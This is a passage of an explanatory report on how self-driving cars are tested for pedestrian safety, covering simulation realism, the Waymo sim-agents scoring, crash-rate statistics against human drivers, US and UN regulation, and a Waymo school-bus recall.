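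Limiting a search to plausible scenarios can exclude events that really happen. A network trained on ordinary recordings might reject a scenario in which another car throws a woman into the next lane, as happened in San Francisco. Developers should therefore use plausibility to decide which failures to examine first, and keep the rejected ones for a person to review.

To check whether a collision was avoidable, Corso and colleagues added some of the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's formal definition of a proper response to danger. A collision counted only if the car had broken those rules for part of the run. The search then found a case in which sensor errors made the car drive into a pedestrian without stopping. This is far more useful to an engineer than a case in which a pedestrian walks into a parked car. In *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based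 falsification*, Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022) also used RSS to guide a search for dangerous pedestrian crossings.

Under the rules that Corso and colleagues chose, a car can be at fault only when a collision is imminent. If a car hit someone stepping out from behind a van only because it was driving past too fast, its response could therefore still count as proper throughout. *Handling Noise* describes a test used by Calò and colleagues that would catch this. They count a collision as avoidable if the same driving system, configured differently, would not have collided. But the result depends on which configurations the developer tries, and if one of them makes the car crawl everywhere, almost any collision would count as avoidable.

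O'Kelly and colleagues rank dangerous events by how likely they are in normal traffic rather than by who is to blame, because any definition of fault is partly subjective. A pedestrian who sprints at a moving car ranks at the bottom because few people do that, while a child who steps out from behind a van ranks near the top even if no driver could have stopped. This suits a developer estimating how many people a car will hit, since an unavoidable collision still injures someone. But the ranking's accuracy depends on the probabilities, which are least certain for the rarest behaviour.

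Likelihood and avoidability are different properties of a collision, so a developer looking for faults can record both. Deleting the unavoidable collisions would be a mistake, because a search that kept only avoidable ones could have discarded every case that exposed Uber's rule against braking hard merely to soften an impact.

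## Checking that simulated pedestrians and sensors are realistic

Every collision a search finds in simulation depends on how the simulator moves pedestrians and what it feeds to the car's sensors. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, where a car passes in simulation but would fail on the road, from false alarms, where the car fails only in simulation.

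A replayed pedestrian can cause either error. Suppose a woman in a recorded drive waited for the car to pass and stepped out half a second later. If the car driven by the software under test arrives one second later than the recorded car, the replayed woman steps out half a second before it reaches her. At 25 mph, the car is then 5.6 m away and can't stop in time. A real woman would have seen it coming and kept waiting, so the collision is a false alarm.

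Suppose a woman in a recording stopped halfway across the road because the driver wasn't slowing down. When a test replays the recording, she stops there even if the software slows the car down. A real woman might have taken that as a sign to walk on, but the test doesn't show how the car would have responded.

Simulated images can mislead too. Suppose a detector finds a rendered pedestrian from 40 m away but a real one, in dark clothes and drizzle, only from 30 m. If the car brakes from 45 mph as in the earlier examples, it stops 1 m short of the simulated pedestrian but hits the real one at about 25 mph.

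### Five ways to move a simulated pedestrian

| Kind of model | What determines the movement | Reaction to the car | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A recorded path | None | Goes wrong when the car drives differently from the recorded one |
| Scripted walker | A destination, a top speed and fixed rules | Simple avoidance at close range | Doesn't judge gaps in traffic |
| Social forces | A pull towards the destination and a push away from obstacles | Grows as the car gets closer | Doesn't decide whether to cross |
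| Perception and decision | Imperfect estimates of approaching traffic and a way of acting on them | Depends on when the car seems likely to arrive | Relies on the researchers' assumptions about people |
| Learned from data | Patterns in recorded traffic | Imitates reactions in the recordings | Has few examples of rare behaviour |

A social-force model calculates the pedestrian's acceleration as

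a = (v₀ − v)/τ + Σ f

Here v is the pedestrian's velocity, v₀ is her preferred velocity, τ sets how quickly she returns to it, and each f is a push away from a person, wall or vehicle. This model can produce believable crowds, but it poorly describes someone at a kerb judging whether a car 40 m away will arrive before she is across.

The choice of pedestrian model can change the result of a test. Wang, Dogar and colleagues, who tuned a car on human-like pedestrians and on a jaywalker, also compared two simulated pedestrians at the same zebra crossing. One was the scripted walker that comes with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The other was COMMOTIONS, the model of human perception and decisions that they used for the tuning. A car approached at 30 km/h, and the pedestrian appeared 6, 10, 14 or 18 s before the car was due to arrive. They ran each combination of pedestrian and timing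 20 times with each of two driving systems.

The COMMOTIONS pedestrian crossed ahead of the car in about 10% of runs at 6 s and nearly all runs at 18 s. Real people also become more willing to cross when they have more time. The scripted walker showed no clear trend and had several collisions, mostly at 10 and 14 s, while the COMMOTIONS pedestrian had none. With one of the driving systems, the scripted walker also caused sharp braking in more than 80% of runs at 6 s, compared with less than 20% for the COMMOTIONS pedestrian.

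A developer who used the scripted walker could have spent weeks fixing collisions that few real people would cause. But the lack of collisions with the COMMOTIONS pedestrian is weak evidence of safety. Each driving system had 80 runs with that pedestrian, and having no collisions in 80 runs is compatible with a collision rate of up to 3.7% at the 95% confidence level.

### The human-like pedestrian of September 2026

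Most models of perception and decision cover only the moment when a pedestrian sets off, often in front of a single car. In September 2026 Wang, Ebel and colleagues published one that handles several lanes of moving traffic and can change its mind in the road. It repeats four steps:

1. The pedestrian notices at most the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, within 70 m, and misjudges their distances slightly.
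2. A Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate motion from noisy measurements, turns those distances into estimates of position, speed and acceleration.
3. Every 0.3 s, a neural network chooses whether to stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s.
4. If the choice has changed, the body responds after a random delay that averages 0.35 s.

When danger appears, the pedestrian keeps walking for about half a second on average before reacting, which takes them another 0.6 m into the road.

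The network learned when to cross by trial and error in CARLA, not from programmed rules. It gained 40 points for reaching the other side and lost 120 if a vehicle hit it. It also lost 3 points for coming within 3 m of a vehicle, and smaller amounts for taking time, running and stepping back.

The researchers then checked the model against ten findings from studies of real pedestrians. Six concern the decision to set off. People hesitate more in dense traffic, and after a long wait they accept a gap they had refused earlier. They cross more readily when a car will take longer to arrive and, for the same arrival time, when it is faster and so further away. If a car is giving way, they set off sooner when it approaches slowly or stops further back. Two more findings are the mid-road behaviours mentioned earlier, which are abandoning the crossing, and running or stepping back to avoid danger.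 The last two are that people tend to cross a wide road in one go when traffic is light, and lane by lane when it is dense.

The model's behaviour generally changed in the same direction as people's. In 6,000 simulated crossings, each step from low to medium to high traffic density multiplied the odds of hesitating by 11.7, of abandoning the crossing by 2.8 and of crossing lane by lane by 2.3. It multiplied the odds of running by only 1.1, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Crossing in one go and crossing lane by lane are alternatives, so the results for these two behaviours count as one test.

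Matching the direction of a trend is also a lenient test. If real people abandoned 1% of crossings and simulated pedestrians abandoned 10%, both figures could still rise with traffic. Wang, Ebel and colleagues plotted human measurements beside the model's only for how pedestrians accept gaps in traffic and how they respond to cars that give way. In those comparisons, the trends matched but the exact timings did not.

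The clearest problem is that vehicles hit the simulated pedestrian unrealistically often. In 10,000 crossings, the pedestrian reached the other side 82.3% of the time, failed to cross within a minute in 10.2% and was in a collision in 7.5%, or about one in every 13. CARLA's walker did much worse, with collisions in 23.3% of 2,000 runs.

Two design choices probably contribute. During training, the researchers switched off the simulated drivers' tendency to give way to pedestrians. They also set rewards that make the pedestrian reckless. Counting only the two largest, a reward of 40 for crossing safely and a penalty of 120 for being hit, crossing is better than staying put whenever the risk of being hit is below 25%, because the two cancel out at that point (0.75 × 40 = 0.25 × 120).

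The collision rate rose to 9.5% on an unfamiliar map, then fell to 8.2% after further training on that map. The model covers only crosswalks and ignores traffic signals. It also doesn't account for interactions with other pedestrians or for what a parked van might hide. It is useful for testing how a car handles someone who hesitates or retreats at a crosswalk, but not yet for estimating how often such encounters end in a collision.

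### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

Researchers use the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge to compare models learned from data. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain the scoring in their paper of the same name. A simulator receives about one second of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

The score uses nine measurements, including speed, distance to the nearest object and whether anyone collided. For each one, the scorers build a histogram from the 32 versions and look up the probability p it gives to what really happened. If a woman walked at 1.4 m/s and a quarter of her simulated speeds fall in the same bar of the histogram, p is 0.25. Over T time steps with recorded values x_t, the result for that measurement is

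m = exp[(1/T) Σ log p(x_t)]

The overall score is a weighted average of the nine results, from 0 to 1, with collisions and road departures counting double.

In the 2023 challenge, a method that assumed constant velocity scored 0.29 and the best entry scored 0.65. Replaying what actually happened scored 0.72, even though a replay doesn't react to the car. The challenge's rules exclude replay, but the score doesn't penalise the failure to react.

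A higher score doesn't guarantee better behaviour in other respects either. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a score of 0.755 for a network trained on 52 days of human driving and 0.725 for one that learned mainly by driving among copies of itself. The higher-scoring network collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks.

Like the benchmark averages, the score barely registers rare pedestrian behaviour. Several details of the scoring also hide the movements that matter most:

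- Speed has no direction, so stepping back counts the same as stepping forward.
- The histograms ignore timing. A pause in the lane can get the same speed result as a pause at the kerb.
- Time to collision covers only road users who are following another one, which leaves out a car heading for someone crossing its path.
- The score excludes anyone who appears after the simulation starts, such as a child coming out from behind a van.

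Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings contain few examples of extreme behaviour. Some entrants also filtered collisions out of their simulations, which removes the events a safety tester most needs. The score is therefore best for comparing simulations of ordinary traffic.

### Reconstructed and generated sensor data

The challenge only involves moving boxes around a map, so it doesn't test perception. To test perception, a simulator must produce camera images and lidar points. Conventional simulators render them from three-dimensional models of streets and people. Reconstruction starts from a recorded drive instead. In one common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, software represents the street as a very large number of soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. It can then show the street from a slightly different position.

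Reconstructed surfaces can look real because they come from real images, but the recording has no data on areas that were hidden from the camera. If the simulated car moves two metres to one side, its view may include a part of the pavement that a parked van had hidden, where a child might be standing.

A generative world model fills in what a recording is missing. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind network trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. It generates both camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's actions and the behaviour of other road users, or add fog or darkness with a text prompt. Waymo says the scenes stay consistent even when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one for pure reconstruction to work. One of its examples is a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, which test cars may rarely encounter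 on the road.

Such cases are also the hardest to check. Lidar reflections depend on shape and material, so if no Waymo car has scanned a costume like that, the model has to estimate them from what it learned from other data. A generated costume could therefore be easier to detect than a real one. Waymo's announcement shows many examples but gives no figures on whether its perception software detects the same people in real and generated data, although the company may well measure this internally.

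Researchers can test whether a simulation is realistic by running the same detector on real data and on a simulated copy. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 105 covered perception, but only 12 dealt with the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Many studies measured detection accuracy, while others measured how closely simulated images resemble real ones. Resemblance is a poor substitute for detection accuracy, because two images that look alike can produce different responses inside a network. Only three studies measured sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together. The review doesn't combine the studies' results, so it doesn't establish how closely detectors' results on simulated pedestrians match their results on real ones.

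Equal average detection rates don't show that simulated pedestrians are realistic. If a detector finds 90% of the real pedestrians and 90% of their simulated copies, it may miss different people each time, so the result could differ for up to 20% of them. A stricter check compares the distance at which the tracker confirms each real pedestrian with the distance at which it confirms the simulated copy. Simulated bad weather needs a similar check. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that, besides setting the right rainfall intensity, testers should check whether simulated rain affects perception as real rain does.

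### What regulators ask for

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, says manufacturers must combine virtual, track and road testing and document the case that the system is safe. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

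The rules may not specify how accurate a simulator has to be. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as relying on "safety assurance" rather than explicit performance metrics, so developers will probably have to propose and defend their own limits. The UN has also been drafting guidance that covers how to assess a simulation's credibility. GlobalAutoRegs lists this guidance as due for further revision before a meeting in September.

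Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that UN guidelines already recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the conditions compared. If a developer has compared the two only for adult dummies in daylight, simulated results for a child at night need a separate justification.

Euro NCAP's protocol for virtual testing also includes physical checks, but it permits idealised perception, in which the simulated car can receive an object's position without detecting it. That can be adequate for testing the brakes, but it provides no evidence that the camera would have detected the pedestrian.

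### Re-running track tests and near misses

The most direct check is to repeat a real test in the simulator. The developer uses the same software version and reproduces the pedestrian dummy's path, the lighting and the car's speed. They then compare the real and simulated runs on when the tracker confirmed the dummy, when the brakes took effect and where the car stopped. Getting the same pass or fail result isn't enough, because two errors can cancel out, such as detecting the dummy too early and braking too weakly. The tests should include some that the car narrowly passed or failed, since a small simulator error can change those results.

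Suppose a developer runs 100 tests both ways, with these invented results:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 90 | 4 |
| Fails in simulation | 2 | 4 |

The verdicts agree 94% of the time, but the simulator missed half of the eight real failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to report all four numbers.

An imperfect simulator can still improve an estimate from the track. Suppose the car fails 10% of a much larger set of simulated runs, and the 100 paired tests are a random sample of the same scenarios. The car failed only 6% of the paired tests in simulation, so they were probably easier than average, and the 8% failure rate on the track is probably too low. A standard correction, called a control variate, is

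estimate = r − β(s − S)

Here r is the failure rate on the track (8%), s is the simulated rate for the same tests (6%), and S is the simulated rate for the larger set (10%). β, which is 0.62 in the table, measures how closely the track results follow the simulated ones. The corrected estimate is 10.5%. Despite the 94% agreement, 100 track tests with the correction are only about as informative as 140 without it.

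Near misses recorded on the road can help show whether simulated pedestrians behave realistically, which track tests with dummies can't. The developer first replays the pedestrian's recorded movements in simulation, with the software version the car was using, and checks that the simulated car brakes when the real one did. They then let a behaviour model control the pedestrian and run the scene many times. The simulated pedestrian needn't do the same thing each time, but if the real one turned back and the simulated one never does in 1,000 runs, the model may be unable to produce that behaviour.

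Checking whether the model produces a behaviour at the right rate takes a sample of ordinary encounters. A single near miss can't show a rate, and a collection of near misses contains too many people who did something unusual. The sample must also exclude recordings used to build the model. If 5% of the model's pedestrians turn back, about ten people should do so in 200 similar real encounters. Finding only two would be strong evidence that the model exaggerates, because if the true rate were 5%, two or fewer would turn back in only about one in 400 such samples. For something that one pedestrian in 10,000 does, the earlier formula for random sampling gives about a million encounters to measure the real rate to within 10%.

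## Judging a system from its record on public roads

Driving on public roads involves real pedestrians, lighting and brakes, so the results don't depend on how accurately a simulator reproduces them. But injuries are rare, so a fleet must drive many millions of miles before its injury rate is reliable. Any comparison with human drivers also depends on how companies and police count crashes.

### From a few crashes to a rate

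If a fleet has k crashes that injure pedestrians in n miles, its estimated rate is k/n. To allow for chance, analysts usually assume that crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, so k follows a Poisson distribution. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the rate at which k or more crashes would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

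| Crashes observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Dividing these limits by n gives the limits for the rate.

There is a shortcut when no crash has occurred. If the true rate is r, the chance of no crash in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 3.0. The upper 95% limit is therefore about 3/n. (The table has 3.7 because its interval leaves only 2.5% above the limit.)

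About 7,100 pedestrians died on US roads in 2024, when vehicles covered roughly 3.3 trillion miles, a rate of 2.2 deaths per billion miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 1.4 billion miles (3 ÷ 2.2 per billion) without killing a pedestrian to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Showing that its rate is less than half the national one would take 2.8 billion miles without a pedestrian death. If the fleet killed one pedestrian, it would need about 2.2 billion miles to show that its rate is below the national one.

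Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026 and says this is too few for a conclusion about deaths. At its recent pace of about 51 million miles a quarter, it would need another five and a half years to reach 1.4 billion. More people walk in cities, so city drivers probably kill more pedestrians per mile than the national average, and comparing Waymo with city drivers might take fewer miles. But Waymo's count of pedestrian deaths may no longer be zero. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that a Waymo was one of the vehicles in a crash that killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault, and it is unclear whether it touched the pedestrian.

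### Waymo's record with pedestrians

Crashes that injure pedestrians are common enough to compare with an estimate for human drivers. Waymo counts seven, presumably including the Santa Monica collision, over the 271.3 million miles, which cover Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance.

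Waymo's rate is therefore 2.6 per 100 million miles, with an interval of 1.0 to 5.3, compared with 34 for the human benchmark. That is about 93% lower, with an interval of 84% to 97% if we treat the benchmark as exact.

The benchmark is an estimate. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the total because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 63 crashes and the reduction would be 89%, with an interval of 77% to 96%. The adjustment therefore increases the estimated advantage but doesn't account for all of it.

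Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do the same. If a robotaxi stopped abruptly and the driver behind swerved into a pedestrian, neither count would include the robotaxi.

Waymo's previous release, with data to March 2026, had six pedestrian crashes against 81 expected. The next 51 million miles therefore added one crash to Waymo's count and 12 to the expected number. The expected number per mile fell slightly, probably because the service had spread to streets where human drivers have fewer crashes.

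Kusano and colleagues at Waymo introduced these methods in two peer-reviewed papers, the first covering 7.1 million miles and the second 56.7 million. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the second paper reported 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians, almost the same as the current figure.

Insurance claims provide a different check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall, and 90% lower than for those driving recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo helped produce that study too, and it doesn't separate pedestrians from other injured people.

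### An independent comparison

IIHS, the insurer-funded safety institute, compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*, preprint). Its researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, instead of correcting for under-reporting by humans.

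By that standard, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The result for pedestrians was inconclusive because Waymo had only one pedestrian crash. That gave a rate 76% lower than the human one, with an interval from 97% lower to 69% higher.

Even that count of one depends on a judgement about which crashes are reportable. Across all the companies, 39 crashes involved contact with a pedestrian, and Teoh and colleagues considered only six of them possibly reportable. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, treated any crash that strikes a pedestrian as reportable. With so few cases, a different rule could double or triple Waymo's count.

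The human benchmarks differ even more. Teoh and colleagues' data give 8.4 police-reported pedestrian crashes per 100 million miles, about a quarter of Waymo's human benchmark. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS comparison covers whole urban areas, including suburbs with few pedestrians, while Waymo's reflects the dense districts where its cars drive.

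The lower benchmark can also be roughly applied to Waymo's longer record. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo had seven, a reduction of 69% (interval 37% to 88%). The comparison mixes different years, cities and definitions, but it suggests that Waymo's advantage with pedestrians is real even if the 93% figure is too high.

### What the comparison can't settle

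Differences in roads and speeds can still distort comparisons with human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, even after they excluded freeways. They could not correct for this difference because mileage by speed limit is not available for either Waymo or human drivers. A fleet with a good record on slow streets could do worse on faster roads, where detecting a pedestrian late can mean hitting them at 45 mph.

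Robotaxis often travel empty, but this can't explain a low rate of pedestrian injuries, because empty seats don't protect people outside the car. Critics often raise this when injuries are compared, since fewer people are inside to be hurt. Jang estimates that it accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in injury severity between automated and human crashes.

Waymo supplies the mileage for all of these comparisons, including the IIHS study, and operators write the crash reports. Outsiders can download Waymo's case list and match it to federal records, so a large omission would be risky but not impossible. Cruise did not fully report that its car had dragged the woman in San Francisco, and NHTSA imposed a consent order on the company in 2024.

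The software also changes while the miles accumulate. Waymo pools data from all its releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes to compare, so the record reveals little about a recent update. At the current rate, a quarter's driving produces about 1.3 pedestrian injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate and Waymo raised an alarm at four or more crashes in a quarter, it would notice the change only about one time in four.

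A low injury rate per mile also doesn't guarantee fewer injuries in a city. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. This is weak evidence against Waymo, because its cars drove about 0.1% of the miles in the wider urban area in 2024. A better objection is that robotaxis may replace bus and train journeys and add traffic. By Waymo's own figures, its pedestrian injury rate is about 8% of the human benchmark, so the service reduces pedestrian injuries if more than about 8% of its miles replace human driving. With the lower IIHS benchmark, that share would have to exceed 31%.

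### What changed in US crash reporting

Since 2021, an NHTSA standing order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, introduced a $1,000 threshold for crashes that cause only property damage. Companies must still report crashes below the threshold if their car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the change was meant to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi.

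Total crash counts from before and after that date are therefore not comparable. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six this year. Waymo may well have improved, but some of that fall must come from the new threshold, because Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the earlier crashes too minor for a person to report.

Pedestrian counts are more stable. Companies must report within five days any crash in which a pedestrian is hit, whatever the damage. According to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), the older wording also covered crashes to which a pedestrian allegedly contributed without being hit, for example by stepping out and making the car swerve into a pole. An analyst who wants a consistent series should count only crashes in which a pedestrian was hit.

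### Other operators

No other US operator publishes enough mileage to calculate a comparable rate. Teoh and colleagues found two possibly reportable pedestrian crashes in Cruise's driverless operation, twice Waymo's number, but without Cruise's mileage we can't tell whether its rate was higher. Zoox had 53 crashes of all kinds in their sample, ten of them possibly reportable, but it also publishes too little mileage to calculate a comparable rate.

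Jang compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for automated vehicles than for human drivers. The method covers every operator but can't measure risk. If pedestrian crashes made up 20% of an operator's total and 5% of the human total, the operator could still hit fewer pedestrians per mile by crashing much less often overall. Jang also groups pedestrians with cyclists and animals.

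The federal files can mislead anyone comparing companies, because Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. When Jang selected only the cases marked "none", 455 of the 456 crashes were Waymo's.

IIHS wants operators to report mileage every month. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add this requirement to the order, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects and not to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards. NHTSA can still ask for mileage during an investigation, and it plans to turn the three-year order into a permanent regulation.

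### An attentive driver as the standard

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A passenger might reasonably expect a robotaxi to match an alert driver. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for alert drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while alert, so it simulates an alert driver with a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict").

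The model has no single reaction time, because drivers respond quickly to a sudden danger and slowly to one that develops gradually. Waymo's researchers start the clock when events first depart from what a driver would expect, such as a pedestrian's first step off the kerb. They then mark the point at which the danger is unmistakable. In its simple form, the model is

response time = a + b × (time the evidence takes to build up)

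The researchers chose a and b by fitting the model to drivers' responses in crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2, a large US study that filmed everyday driving. The fit is good evidence of how drivers respond in the kinds of conflict common in those recordings, but weaker evidence of how they respond to a child running out from behind a van.

Waymo then placed the model and its own software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. When each had to respond to another road user's mistake, the model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software avoided 75%.

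The model responds only once the conflict appears, so it doesn't include a driver who slows down beforehand because a child might be there. This omission matters most for hidden pedestrians. The next table uses the earlier case of someone stepping out 12 m ahead, here a child, with the same braking.

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 25 mph | 0.5 s | Impact at about 13 mph |
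| Attentive driver at the same speed | 25 mph | 1.0 s | Impact at about 24 mph |
| Driver who had already slowed | 15 mph | 1.0 s | Stops 2 m short |

An automated system can do much better than a model of an attentive driver and still hit a child whom a more cautious driver would have avoided by going slower. Waymo's comparison after the Santa Monica crash could not rule this out. A better reference model would base its approach speed on how careful drivers behave near schools and parked vans, rather than use the automated car's speed.

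### Deciding whether to deploy

Since a new system has no road record, its developer has to argue from other evidence that it is safe enough. This argument is called a safety case, and UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, describes what it should cover. For example, the developer might claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk to people who come out from behind parked vehicles. It would support that claim with smaller ones about approach speed, detection distance and braking, and support those with track tests, simulations checked against reality, and road data.

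UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment and for indicators that would reveal a false claim after deployment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. For the parked vehicles, an indicator could be how often the car passes them too fast to stop for someone stepping out. This would give a warning long before the injury rate did. But the developer still writes the argument, and a hazard nobody considered may not be covered by any claim or indicator.

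Waymo says it assesses each software release against its own acceptance criteria before deployment, and uses the injury figures afterwards to check whether that process works. It does not treat a crash rate lower than that of human drivers as proof that a release is safe enough.

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer must get an authority's approval before putting a fully automated vehicle on the road, by showing, among other things, that it is free of unreasonable risk. As adopted, the regulation covered only small series, which for cars means 1,500 of each type a year. It suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 600 million miles at an average of 20 mph. No developer can do that before launch, so approval has to depend largely on the safety case.

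The UN rules adopted in June 2026 take a similar approach. Besides the safety case, they call for an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety and for reports on vehicles in service. The rules come in two forms, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. The second form doesn't bind US manufacturers until the US government puts it into national law.

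For now, the US has no federal approval test for how a self-driving car drives. States can require permits, as California does, but federal oversight mostly begins after deployment, when NHTSA can investigate a defect and require a recall.

### A good average and a repeatable failure

A recall can address a failure that the injury rate doesn't show. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes one that affected all 3,067 Waymo cars capable of driverless operation. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as blocking it. Those cars drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, when children may be crossing.

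The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so its pedestrian injury count did not change.

Waymo didn't decide on a recall until 2 December, after every car had the new software. When an owner can update its fleet remotely, a recall is often a public record of a repair rather than a way to get cars repaired. This was also true of recall 26E087. The record is still valuable because it gives regulators and other developers the triggering condition and the cause, but it doesn't prove that the repair is complete. A year later, NHTSA opened a new investigation into Waymo's behaviour around school buses.

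A fleet's average, like a detector's overall miss rate, can also hide a failure that injures people. Suppose one group, such as wheelchair users, accounts for 1% of the pedestrian injury crashes that human drivers would have had, or 0.93 of the 93 in Waymo's benchmark. If the cars hit people in this group three times as often as human drivers do, they would have about three such crashes. With four crashes involving other pedestrians, the total would still be seven and the published reduction would still be 93%. For a group that accounts for 0.1% of the crashes, the rate could be 30 times that of human drivers without changing the total or the published reduction.

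There is no evidence that Waymo's seven crashes follow such a pattern, but the total alone can't rule one out. The risk is greater for software than for people because every car with the same release will tend to repeat the same mistake whenever its triggering condition occurs, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. To look for a pattern, an analyst has to read the individual reports and compare what the pedestrians were doing, what they looked like and what was hiding them. Those details can be missing from the public reports because the order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential.
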